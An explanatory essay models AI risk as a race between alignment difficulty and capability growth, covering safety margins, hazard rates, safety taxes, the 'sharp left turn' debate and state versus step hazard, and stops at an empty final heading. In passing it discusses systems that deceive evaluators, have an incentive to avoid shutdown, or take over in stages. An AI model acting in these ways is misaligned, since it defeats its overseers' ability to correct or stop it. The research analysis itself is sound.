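# Models of AI risk as a race between alignment difficulty and capability growth

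## What is the race between alignment and capability?

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A misaligned system has goals that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. The gravest danger researchers associate with misalignment is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, uses this term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are, with some considering them implausible and others thinking they could end in human extinction. In the models that follow, "catastrophe" means an irreversible loss of control.

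In race models, danger can rise with capability, meaning how powerful the most advanced AI systems are. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, gives two reasons: as systems grow stronger, they become more likely to adopt unintended aims and harder to control. The claim about aims is open to dispute. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that, by several measures, AI systems have so far become more aligned as they became more capable. He adds that the improvement has not been large enough to match the higher stakes. Even on his more hopeful reading, a stronger system needs more safety than a weaker one because people use it where failures do more harm.

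Alignment is also not the only protection. Developers might keep a misaligned system under control with enough other safety measures, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cautions that what counts as enough depends on how capable the system is. That dependence is the starting point of every race model. The models have three ingredients:

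- The *capability path* C(t) is the capability level of the most advanced systems at date t.
- The *difficulty curve* D(C) is the amount of safety knowledge that people need in order to keep risk acceptable at capability level C.
- The *safety stock* S(t) is the usable safety knowledge and methods that researchers have accumulated by date t.

Treating capability and safety as single numbers is a simplification. AI systems are strong at some tasks and weak at others, and safety knowledge has no natural unit. Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *Safety tax functions* suggests measuring each level of capability or safety by the amount of work expected to reach it. Both can then be expressed in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months.

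In these models, the difficulty of aligning a system depends on its capability, not on when it is built. Slowing down therefore gives developers more time before they have to align a system of a given power, but doesn't make that system any easier to align. The delay helps only if the stock of safety research grows in the meantime.

### Two finish lines

The simplest version of the race comes from online forums for alignment research. In this version, no AI system below some capability threshold is powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The race is between building the first system at that threshold and becoming able to align such a system. If developers build the system before anyone can align it, the outcome is failure.

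In this version, the difficulty curve is a single step: alignment difficulty is near zero below the threshold, then jumps to the level required to align a dangerous system. All that matters is whether alignment research finishes before capabilities reach the threshold. If the research needs ten more years, it will be in time for a threshold twelve years away but too late for one five years away. Two people can therefore agree about how hard alignment is and still disagree about the danger, because they expect the threshold at different times.

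Neither date is known, so the risk is the probability that the capability date comes first. Comparing the average dates can hide this risk. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment will be ready in either 5 or 15 years and that capability will reach the threshold in either 10 or 20, with even odds for each and the two dates independent. On average, alignment is ready five years before capability reaches the threshold, but there is a one in four chance that capability comes first, because it takes 10 years and alignment takes 15.

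A good outcome requires alignment to reach the threshold before capability does, but this is not sufficient, because developers go on to build stronger systems. A method that aligned the first dangerous system may not work on its successors, so failure can still come later if alignment does not keep improving in proportion to capability. The requirement therefore has to apply at every capability level, not only at a single threshold.

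### The safety margin

The general version calls the world safe at date t as long as

S(t) ≥ D(C(t)).

The safety margin is the difference between the two sides, M(t) = S(t) − D(C(t)). A negative margin is a shortfall.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) states the same condition in units of capability. It defines a developer's safety range as the highest capability level the developer can develop or deploy safely, and its capability frontier as the level it has reached so far. The developer's AI is safe if and only if the safety range is above the capability frontier. In terms of the earlier condition, the safety range at a given date is the highest capability level whose requirement the safety stock covers. If the difficulty curve always rises, the two conditions agree except when the range and frontier are equal. The practical advantage of using units of safety is that they show the slope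 of the difficulty curve.

The slope appears when one asks how the margin changes over time. By the chain rule,

dM/dt = dS/dt − D′(C) × dC/dt,

where D′(C) is the slope of the difficulty curve at the current capability level, meaning the extra safety knowledge that one more unit of capability calls for. Suppose the margin is exactly zero. It stays at zero or above only if dM/dt is not negative, which requires

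dS/dt ≥ D′(C) × dC/dt.

The safety stock must grow at least as fast as the slope of the difficulty curve times the speed of capability growth. Doubling both the slope and the speed quadruples the required pace of safety research. Where the curve is flat, capability can grow quickly without requiring much more safety research.

A developer with a positive margin can fall behind this pace until the margin runs out. If the margin is 10 units and safety research runs 2 units a month below the required pace, the margin lasts five months. If there is already a shortfall, matching the required pace only keeps it constant. To close it, safety research has to run faster than that pace, or capability growth has to slow down.

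Dividing both sides by the speed of capability growth gives dS/dC ≥ D′(C). On a graph with capability along the bottom, the line of safety achieved must be at least as steep as the line of safety required. Barak describes his main technical research in similar terms, as an effort to increase the slope of the "alignment line". A finding that each generation of models is better aligned than the last shows that dS/dC is positive, but not that it is at least D′(C).

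### An illustration with growth rates

Suppose, for illustration, that the difficulty curve is D = C^1.5 and that capability doubles every 6 months. (Gan notes that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled at about that rate since the early 2010s, though compute is only an input to capability.) Over a year, capability grows fourfold and the requirement grows by a factor of 4^1.5, or 8. That is three doublings in twelve months, so the requirement doubles every 4 months.

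Now let the safety stock double every 6 months, as fast as capability itself, and start it at twice what is needed.

| Month | Capability C | Required safety D | Safety stock S | Margin S − D | Ratio S/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 18 | 8 | 22.6 | 16 | −6.6 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 16 | 64 | 32 | −32 | 0.5 |

The reserve is gone after a year. A larger head start delays this but does not prevent it. If the stock begins at k times the requirement, the two meet after 12 × log₂(k) months, so each doubling of the head start adds a year. A tenfold head start lasts a little over three years, and a thousandfold one about ten.

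The margin in the table grows for about the first five months and then starts to shrink, though at month 6 it is still larger than at the start. Anyone who watched only the margin during those first months would conclude that safety was pulling ahead. The ratio of stock to requirement falls from the first day, so it is the better warning sign when both quantities grow exponentially.

If the difficulty curve has the form C^α, and capability and the safety stock both grow at steady percentage rates, the requirement grows α times as fast as capability. The safety stock keeps up in the long run only if it grows at least that fast. Canale (2026) bases his framework in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* on the same comparison. He writes the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target as a constant times N^α, where N is capability, and calls the case where α is above 1 "alignment debt". In his toy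 model, correcting failures uses up part of a capability budget that grows with the model. He proves that if α is above 1 and the model grows at a constant rate, the budget runs out in finite time, at any growth rate and from any starting position. His "debt" world also uses an exponent of 1.5, which he picked for illustration, and he makes no claim about where current frontier models stand.

The dividing line is at 1 only if safety effort grows in proportion to capability. Canale points out that if the budget grows as N^β, the line is at β. The exponent also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If we measured capability by the square of C, the exponent would be 0.75 instead of 1.5 and capability would double every 3 months, but the requirement would still double every 4 months and the safety stock every 6. We therefore can't learn much about danger from the exponent without also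 knowing how fast capability grows on the same scale. A power law may also be the wrong form, and a curve that flattens or peaks leads to quite different races.

### From a sharp line to a hazard

The margin condition divides the world too crudely into safe and unsafe. It ignores how long a shortfall lasts, so a week-long shortfall and an equal one lasting five years both count as unsafe, although the longer one gives a catastrophe far more opportunity to happen. It also implies that a developer just above the threshold runs no risk and one just below it is doomed. Cotton-Barratt writes that "safety isn't a binary", since there is always some risk and further investment can reduce it.

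The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe arrives, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is λ per month, the probability of having avoided catastrophe shrinks by the fraction λ dt over a short interval dt. Compounding these reductions gives a survival probability of e^(−H), where the cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over all the months so far. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 1 − e^(−H).

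Gan's example uses a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard, H, is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened. The difference grows over longer periods. After 100 months at the same hazard, H is 1 and the probability is 63 percent, whereas adding the monthly figures would give 100 percent. Because hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added across months or developers, the models work with H and convert it to a probability at the end.

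Proposals for regulation have begun to use the same quantity. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could require each frontier company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent per month, as judged by third-party assessors. If three companies each stayed at the cap for a year, the cumulative hazard would be 0.36 and the probability of catastrophe about 30 percent. The proposal calls this threshold enormously high and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. For an aircraft flying continuously, the aviation limit works out to less than one in a million per month, which is more than ten thousand times stricter than the cap for a single company.

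A monthly hazard of 1 percent can describe chance events that could strike in any month, or it can express uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Suppose there is an even chance that the true hazard is zero and an even chance that it is 0.02 a month. The average is 0.01, and the probability of catastrophe within one year is about 11 percent, roughly the same as with a constant hazard of 0.01. Over ten years, the constant hazard gives 70 percent and the mixture only 45 percent, because each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the true hazard is zero. The formula remains correct, but the hazard used in it has to fall as time passes without a catastrophe.

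The moment of catastrophe is also less sharply defined than in the mathematical models. The AI Futures Project expects an AI takeover to involve many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. An assessor could place the catastrophe early, when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its datacenter, or late, when more than a billion people are dead. Governments may still be able to act when an early marker is reached, but people may find it harder to agree on early markers. Two assessors who choose different markers will report different hazards for the same situation.

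None of this makes the difficulty curve redundant, since a hazard and a tolerance for risk together define one. Gan measures safety knowledge by the protection it gives, so that a stock S multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). Leaving aside the pace of development, on which part of the danger may also depend, write λ₀(C) for the monthly hazard of a model with capability C and no protection, and c for the highest hazard that society will accept. The actual hazard stays within the limit if λ₀(C) × e^(−S) ≤ c, which rearranges to

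S ≥ ln(λ₀(C)/c).

The right-hand side is the difficulty curve. If an unprotected model carries a hazard of 0.08 a month and the limit is 0.01, safety knowledge has to cut the danger by a factor of eight. That takes three halvings, or about 2.1 in Gan's units. Lowering the limit to 0.001 adds another 2.3 at every capability level. (A stock in these units is not comparable with the one in the table above: doubling it from 2.1 to 4.2 would divide the hazard by about 64 instead of eight.)

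Each level of tolerated risk has its own difficulty curve, which shows how much safety investment is needed to stay within that level as capability grows. Cotton-Barratt plots these curves together as contours. He expects them to lie close together when people understand a problem well and extra safety mostly means adding redundancy against accidents. When people have little idea how hard the problem is, as may be true of AI, the contours are far apart, and the same investment might leave either a small risk or a very large one.

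## What shapes can the difficulty curve take?

The growth-rate example used a curve that climbs forever at a steady percentage rate, but many technical problems do not behave like that. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt begins with two extreme cases. A once-and-done problem has a solution that engineers can keep applying with little effort however far the technology advances, so its difficulty curve rises until someone finds the solution and then flattens. Fire-resistant materials, for example, work even in buildings far larger than anyone first planned. An ongoing problem changes along with the technology, so its curve keeps climbing. The work of computer security never ends, for example, because each advance in computing infrastructure opens new routes for attackers.

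Most real problems are partly once-and-done and partly ongoing. Error-correcting codes solve the problem of noisy signals, but they always make transmission slightly less efficient. In computer security, new vulnerabilities keep appearing, but many have clean fixes. Safety researchers have to win the race only once if alignment is mostly once-and-done, but they have to keep pace for as long as capability grows if it is mostly ongoing.

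### From a requirement to a tax

Cotton-Barratt measures capability and safety by the work that goes into them. The safety tax is the ratio of the safety work needed to the capability work done. If developers have spent $10 billion on capability and need $1 billion of safety work to keep the result safe, the tax is 10 percent. Both totals include the cost of research and the cost of applying it, so the tax also depends somewhat on how much research and how much application people do.

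On ordinary axes, a constant tax is a straight line through the origin. The lines for 0.1 percent and 1 percent lie almost on top of each other, and a period of small investments disappears into the corner of the graph. Logarithmic axes solve both problems. If the requirement is D = τC, where τ is the tax rate, then

log D = log C + log τ.

On log-log axes, every constant tax is a 45-degree line, and a higher rate moves the line up. If the difficulty curve stays below the 10 percent line, a society that always spends a tenth as much on safety as on capability will be safe. Wherever the curve is steeper than 45 degrees, the required tax rises with capability. For the power law D = C^α, the tax is C^(α−1). With the exponent of 1.5 from the earlier example, each hundredfold increase in capability raises the tax tenfold.

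His last version of the graph puts the tax itself on the vertical axis. For a once-and-done problem, the safety requirement stays constant while capability investment grows, so the tax falls towards zero. For a mixed problem, it falls towards a positive level. Suppose that systems need no safety work until capability investment reaches 100 units, and then need a solution that costs 200 units, plus upkeep equal to 5 percent of capability investment. The tax jumps from zero to 205 percent, then falls to 25 percent when capability investment reaches 1,000 units and 7 percent at 10,000, approaching 5 percent in the long run. Meanwhile, required safety rises from 205 units to 250 and then 700. After the tax peaks, safety needs a smaller share of the effort, but this does not mean that alignment has become easier.

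### Four features of the tax

Cotton-Barratt names four features of the tax curve that affect how hard it is for a society to keep spending enough on safety, and guesses at their order of importance, putting the height of the peak first. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to pay, whereas spending 1,000 times as much on safety as on capability would take very serious coordination.

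Second, a sharp rise can force developers to change almost everything they are doing, even if the peak is modest. Suppose they have put 100 units of work into capability and 10 into safety, and the tax climbs from 10 to 50 percent over the next 10 units of capability. At 110 units of capability they need 55 units of safety, so 45 of the next 55 units of work, more than four-fifths, must go into safety. Cotton-Barratt notes that if capability arrives in large jumps, nearly all new work may have to go into safety for a while after each jump.

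He ranks the duration of the peak third, because people may accept a large expense more readily if it is a one-off. The long-run level comes last, but it still matters because competition will eventually wear down any safety spending that developers can avoid. The ranking is a guess about how much safety spending people can coordinate. It may not hold when the amount of safety work is fixed in advance, as in the four-curve example below.

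His argument that the curve usually has a peak starts from its two ends. A powerless technology needs hardly any safety work, so the tax begins near zero. At technological maturity, nothing important is left to discover about capability or safety, so the tax settles at whatever is needed to run the finished technology safely. In between, developers have to do safety research as well as operate the technology safely, which can push the tax above its final level.

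Cotton-Barratt allows for several peaks, as a technology passes through different regimes, and for no peak above the long-run level. He thinks the second case is most likely if people finish the safety research before they finish making the technology efficient. The argument for a peak also depends on research taking a large share of the resources needed for safety. If the resources needed to supervise each system kept rising until the technology matured, the long-run level could be the highest point. For AI, he expects safety requirements to be highest when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

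Cotton-Barratt's risk contours show the tax needed to stay within a given level of risk. Readers can also start from the tax they expect the world to take on and see which contours it crosses. A constant tax of 10 percent might keep risk very low for weak systems but leave it much higher near the peak.

The contours may draw closer together as researchers learn how hard the problem is. But they stay spread out if, after the investment, developers still cannot tell whether they have dealt with the problem.

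### Easy and hard worlds

Researchers on alignment forums reached a similar view by asking which methods would be enough to align AI. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) expands on a suggestion by Anthropic's Chris Olah that alignment could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. Each level describes what it would take to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society.

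| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, if developers avoid plainly bad goals |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
| 3 | Human feedback plus AI feedback that covers unusual cases |
| 4 | AI tools that help people supervise work they could not judge alone |
| 5 | Better supervision methods, developed with AI research assistants |
| 6 | Supervision that also examines the model's internal processes |
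| 7 | Experiments on contained but potentially catastrophic systems |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how models generalise |
| 9 | A new kind of AI in place of deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

Up to level 3, developers can rely on ordinary human judgement of how a system behaves. Martin assumes that from level 4 on, a system that understands its own situation may have learned to please its evaluators without adopting the goals they intended. From level 8 on, dangerous behaviour appears too suddenly, or in systems too powerful, for developers to experiment safely.

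The scale ranks the levels but does not measure the distance between them, so subtracting one level from another does not give a safety margin. Martin suspects big jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Even if the required level rose by one with each generation of models, the research effort needed could rise much faster.

The scale concerns a single target, transformative AI, but Martin thinks it plausible that stronger systems need higher levels. In 2023 he placed GPT-4 between levels 2 and 3, about the same level as the methods then in use, and imagined a successor that would need level 5. He describes alignment as keeping available methods ahead of what frontier systems require, which is the margin condition.

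Stephen McAleese's *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* (2023) treats capability as a separate axis. McAleese thinks alignment difficulty is probably proportional to capability, which would make the difficulty curve a straight line. In a discussion with Martin under the essay, he proposed that optimists and pessimists disagree about how steep that line is. In an easy world, stronger systems naturally follow instructions and learn complex human values, so few new problems appear as capability grows. In the easiest world, arbitrarily capable systems are no harder to align than current ones. In a hard world, the line is steep because greater capability makes deception and self-preservation much more likely.

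Suppose safety research adds one unit a year and is only just keeping up with capability. If each unit of capability requires half a unit of safety, capability can grow by two units a year. If each requires five units of safety, capability can grow by only a fifth of a unit a year. McAleese concludes that in hard worlds people can keep up only by limiting capability progress. They could also expand safety research, but if the line were ten times as steep, they would need ten times as much research to support the same growth in capability.

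His own essay gives a reason to doubt that the line stays straight. He thinks researchers can probably align systems below human level by trial and error, but expects this to become harder once systems can deceive their evaluators or have reasons to preserve themselves. If researchers learn less from each round of experiments, further protection takes more work, and a curve measured in work bends upwards.

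Martin pointed out in the same exchange that people who disagree about alignment difficulty often also disagree about how capable an aligned AI must be before it can reduce the danger from other AI systems. Someone who thinks a fairly modest system could do enough can be hopeful even if the upper part of the curve is very steep, because they think only the lower part has to be solved.

### A curve that jumps

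A steady slope, even a steep one, gives researchers some warning. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) describes a case with very little warning. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment, where generalising means carrying over to situations unlike those in training. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will carry over to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough for it to threaten the whole world, but that its alignment will not carry over with them. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn". It is a jump in the difficulty curve, because simple training appears to be enough until the AI reaches some capability level, and just above that level it falls far short.

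Soares's main reason is that good reasoning has a common structure that good goals lack. Systems trained on many different tasks tend to learn the same ways to think accurately and make useful plans. The same reasoning can serve different goals, and no equally strong pressure moves a system's goals towards those its developers prefer. Greater capability can also undo earlier safeguards. Developers may have trained a system to accept being shut down, but a system that plans well has an incentive to avoid shutdown, whatever its goals are.

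His precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, yet people do not treat that as their aim in life, and they invented condoms once they understood reproduction. Their abilities carried over to new problems much better. Humans reached the Moon without having been selected for rocket engineering.

Soares denies that alignment is extraordinarily difficult as a technical problem. He compares it with mastering a scientific field, which people have done many times. So his difficulty curve need not rise especially high. He is pessimistic because he thinks the hard part arrives suddenly and almost nobody is working on it beforehand.

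*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, makes the same contrast with examples from current training. Suppose flawed data has taught a model that the answer to a problem with logarithms almost always starts with 2. When the model uses that rule in real work, its results contradict each other or its code fails, so it can find the error and stop relying on the rule. Now suppose flawed data has taught a model to seem nice and also to make people dependent on it. No code fails as a result, and nothing else in the outside world signals that something is wrong. The model's other desires determine whether it tries to remove the desire to make people dependent.

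This is a good reason to expect the curve to keep rising, since a flaw in a model's goals can persist while its abilities improve. A jump would also require something about capability to change abruptly, and critics have mostly attacked the evolutionary evidence that it will.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the rapid growth in human capabilities to culture, which eased a bottleneck that AI development does not share. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes accumulate. Culture let humans keep part of what each generation learned. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, so even if only one part in 10,000 of the learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI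 developers already put their computing power into large training runs instead of spreading it over vast numbers of short-lived learners, so they cannot get a similar jump by removing this bottleneck.

Pope also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the techniques. Engineers might need to readjust human-feedback training for a new model architecture, but they would not have to start over. His main exception is for methods that depend on a model's internal structure. If he is right, each advance adds a modest amount of work and the difficulty curve rises without a jump.

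The list is weaker evidence than the argument about culture. Most of its entries, such as better training recipes and more efficient use of hardware, improve existing kinds of model. Success with those would not show what happens when a system starts to learn in a different way. Pope himself asks researchers to measure how far new capabilities interfere with old alignment techniques. He also thinks a fast takeoff is still possible through AI systems that do AI research or collect their own training data. He considers the second route riskier because it could lead a model away from human-compatible values.

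Steven Byrnes accepts much of Pope's criticism of the evolutionary analogy but thinks the case for a jump still holds. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he argues that humans leapt ahead not only by passing on knowledge but also by judging which new ideas make sense and building on the good ones without limit. An AI that could do this in every field would keep creating options that its developers had not considered when they trained it. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that public models could not yet do this to any significant degree. Progress in mathematics would not show that a model could do this in every field if a proof checker supplied the judgement, because no such checker exists for law, military strategy or running a business.

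The opposite claim is that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Millidge (2024) argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. He points out that reward models, which score a system's outputs during training, are often much smaller and easier to train than the rest of the system, and are sometimes a single layer on top of the main model. Byrnes illustrates the intuition by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but knows that he is against it. An AI could likewise learn what people want well before it gained the power to act on it. The difficulty curve would then flatten early, as it does for a once-and-done problem.

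Millidge's point is strongest as a claim about how well AI systems will understand human preferences. A small scoring layer can draw on everything the main model has learned, so capable systems will plausibly find those preferences easy to predict. But Soares worries about what a system tries to achieve, and a system can predict preferences without sharing them. Byrnes thinks much depends on supervision. If people review each new idea an AI produces, they can say what they want as new options appear. He doubts that people will still be reviewing each idea once systems can make discoveries on their own.

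Alignment training can evidently carry over to new tasks. In 2026 OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 evaluations outside its training, including tests of deception and of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). This does not show whether alignment training also carries over to much greater capability, and Soares wrote in 2022 that he expected systems to do better on alignment tests before the turn.

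That makes his claim awkward to test, as he admits. People who doubt it now may go on doubting it until it is too late. But he names some evidence that could change his mind, such as a better technical understanding of intelligence. He might also change his view if systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, although he could not specify them in advance.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing jumps in capability over time with jumps in the difficulty curve at a particular capability level. If the curve is the straight line D = C and the safety stock is 5, an overnight jump in capability from 4 to 7 turns a margin of 1 into a shortfall of 2, even though the curve is smooth. Developers can avoid this by building intermediate models and stopping to do safety research between them. Smaller steps do not remove a jump in the curve itself, because some model will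 always be the first one above it.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that if each model is only 10 percent more capable than the last, methods that work on one will probably work on the next. This is a good answer to concerns about a leap in capability, but it relies on the difficulty curve having no jump. Martin draws a similar distinction. Very fast but continuous progress might look like a sharp left turn to the outside world, but inside the laboratory, AI systems could still oversee slightly stronger ones.

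### Four curves with the same endpoint

A simple example shows how much the shape can matter. Capability rises by one unit a year, from 0 to 10. The safety stock starts at 1 and also grows by one unit a year, so S = 1 + t. All four difficulty curves require 10 units of safety at capability 10. The table gives the results at this speed and at double speed, until capability reaches 10.

| Difficulty curve | Capability +1 a year | Capability +2 a year |
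|---|---|---|
| Straight: D = C | No shortfall | Shortfall from year 1, reaching 4 |
| Steep early: D = 10√(C/10) | Shortfall from about year 0.1 to 7.9, at worst 1.5 | Shortfall from the first month, reaching 4 |
| Steep late: D = C²/10 | No shortfall | Shortfall from about year 3.3, reaching 4 |
| Jump from 1 to 10 at C = 7 | Shortfall from year 7 to 9, at worst 2 | Shortfall from year 3.5, at worst 5.5 |

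At the slower speed, all four cases end with a safety stock of 11 and a requirement of 10, but on two of the curves the stock is below the requirement for years along the way. Someone who knew only how hard the final system was to align, and how much safety work researchers would do by then, would miss this and rate all four cases equally safe.

When difficulty rises steeply early on, the stock of safety knowledge temporarily falls short of the requirement. The shortfall is largest after two and a half years, when the requirement is 5 units and the stock is 3.5. An extra 1.5 units at the start would prevent the shortfall, but the same amount added in year 9 would be too late to reduce it. This shortfall is smaller at its peak than the one after the jump, but it lasts almost four times as long.

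The curve that is steep late looks reassuring for longer than it should. The margin grows from 1 to 3.5 over the first five years, then shrinks back to 1 by year 10. If capability and safety both continue at the same pace, the stock falls short from about year 10.9. This happens even though safety research hasn't slowed, because the steeper part of the curve raises the requirement faster than research adds to the stock.

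The jump gives the least warning. Just before capability reaches 7, the stock is 8 and the requirement is 1, the largest margin in the example. At 7, the requirement rises to 10, leaving a shortfall of 2. If developers paused capability just below the jump for two years and continued safety research, the stock would reach 10 and they could cross without a shortfall.

How suddenly the requirement rises matters, even if it reaches the same height. Suppose it climbs steadily from 1 to 10 between capability 7 and capability 9, instead of all at once. If capability grows by one unit a year, the climb takes two years, and the safety stock is just enough throughout, with no margin left in year 9. Byrnes guesses that the transition he fears would be more gradual than a single training run and might take a couple of years. In this example, that would be barely enough time if researchers used all of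 it, but Byrnes expects them to waste it.

Doubling the speed of capability growth removes most of the differences at the end. Capability reaches 10 in year 5, when the safety stock is only 6, so every curve leaves a shortfall of 4. The straight line, which was safe throughout at the original speed, now fails after one year. The curve that is steep late stays safe until about year 3.3, when capability is above 6.5.

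With the jump, developers reach the dangerous level in year 3.5 instead of year 7, and the pause they need grows from two years to five and a half. In both cases they cannot safely cross until year 9, when the stock reaches 10. Faster progress below the jump does not bring that date forward unless the stronger models also speed up safety research.

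## Does danger come from having a powerful model or from building the next one?

In the four-curve example, slowing capability growth could only help. That may not be true in a model with a hazard, where risk accumulates for as long as a danger lasts. If a dangerous model is already in use, delaying its successor gives it more time to cause a catastrophe. The effect of slowing down therefore depends on whether the danger comes from having a powerful model or from building the next one.

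In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, which comes from being in a dangerous situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts, from step risk, which comes from moving to a new situation. Gan applies the distinction to AI. State hazard comes from an existing model, which has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it stays in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan compares state hazard to the cold and thin air that threaten a climber for every day spent high on a mountain, and step hazard to the danger of a fall, which depends on the distance climbed.

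Suppose a lab has ten capability levels left to cross. Each month adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, and each new level adds 0.02. At one level a month, the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is a 26 percent chance of catastrophe. At half that speed, the state part doubles and the total is 0.4, or 33 percent. If the lab stops for good after five levels, it avoids the last five steps, but the monthly hazard continues. After 15 months at a standstill, the lab has run as much risk as if it had gone on to the tenth level at the original speed. (This assumes that the danger ends at the tenth level, an assumption that also matters in Gan's model.)

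### When faster progress is safer

The fullest argument that speed can reduce risk comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their subject is technology in general, and catastrophe for them means human extinction or an equally permanent loss. In their first model all risk is state risk, so the hazard δ(A) depends only on the technology level A. Since a small rise dA takes dA/(dA/dt) of time, they can add up the hazard over technology levels instead of dates:

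H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA.

Doubling the speed at which the world passes a given level halves the risk at that level. If H is finite, any acceleration along the path lowers H. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. People living through an acceleration might still think it had made them less safe, because it can bring a more dangerous period forward and raise the hazard at the time.

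A permanent halt is the worst choice in this model because it fixes the hazard at its current level, and any constant hazard above zero eventually produces a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster.

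*Strategy* (2026), published by the business newsletter 2PM, concludes from their work that a pause only lengthens exposure to danger. That is true if nobody learns anything during the pause and development then resumes at the old pace. But a one-year pause adds only one year of the current hazard, which may be small, and safety research done in that year can reduce every later hazard. The argument about permanent halts doesn't settle whether such a pause is worthwhile.

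Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show how their result can fail. Suppose the hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as policies and protective tools improve. Suppose also that x = (1 + t)^(−2) however fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−1.5), the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−0.5), the cumulative hazard is infinite, and the chance of survival is zero. People who describe AI risk as a race worry about this situation, in which capability speeds up and safety does not. In the state-risk model, faster progress is reliably safer only if it also speeds up protection.

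They do give a reason to expect that it would. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last, the hazard under the best available policy can first rise and then fall. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar rise and fall in pollution that some economists expect as countries develop.

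In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard is now about 0.1 percent a year and starts to fall after roughly another 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent, and an overnight leap of ten years in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points. This mechanism is too slow to help much in an AI takeoff that lasts 18 months. It also requires governments to respond well to danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower development safer.

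### The two hazards in one equation

Gan's model puts state and step hazard in the same equation. He measures capability F on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period. At 0, AI fully automates software engineering, and at 1 it surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The hazard per month is

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the monthly state hazard of a model with capability F before any protection. The function k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by the speed of progress, dF/dt, gives a monthly hazard. Safety knowledge S reduces both kinds of hazard by the same factor.

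For example, suppose h is 0.02 a month, k is 0.3 per unit of capability, and capability rises by 0.1 a month. The unprotected hazard is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 a month, and enough safety knowledge to halve it makes it 0.025. With the same safety knowledge, doubling the speed of progress would raise the hazard to 0.04. Stopping progress would lower it only to 0.01, because the existing model would still be dangerous.

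To isolate the effect of speed, set S to zero and consider a lab that never pauses. If the takeoff period lasts T months, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫₀ᵀ h(F) dt + ∫₀ᵀ k(F) × (dF/dt) dt.

In the second integral, (dF/dt) dt is just dF, the capability gained in a short interval. In the first, dt can be replaced by dF/(dF/dt), as in the state-risk model above. Both integrals then run over capability levels:

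H = ∫₀¹ h(F)/(dF/dt) dF + ∫₀¹ k(F) dF.

Gan's accounting identity has a state part and a step part. The state part multiplies the state hazard at each level by the time the lab spends there. The step part depends only on which levels the lab crosses, not on how fast it crosses them. Halving the speed everywhere therefore doubles the state part and leaves the step part unchanged.

During a pause, the lab stays at a single level. There is no step hazard, but the lab's existing model still adds a hazard of h(F) every month. Whether the pause changes the risk of later levels depends on how fast the lab crosses them when it resumes.

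### An 18-month takeoff

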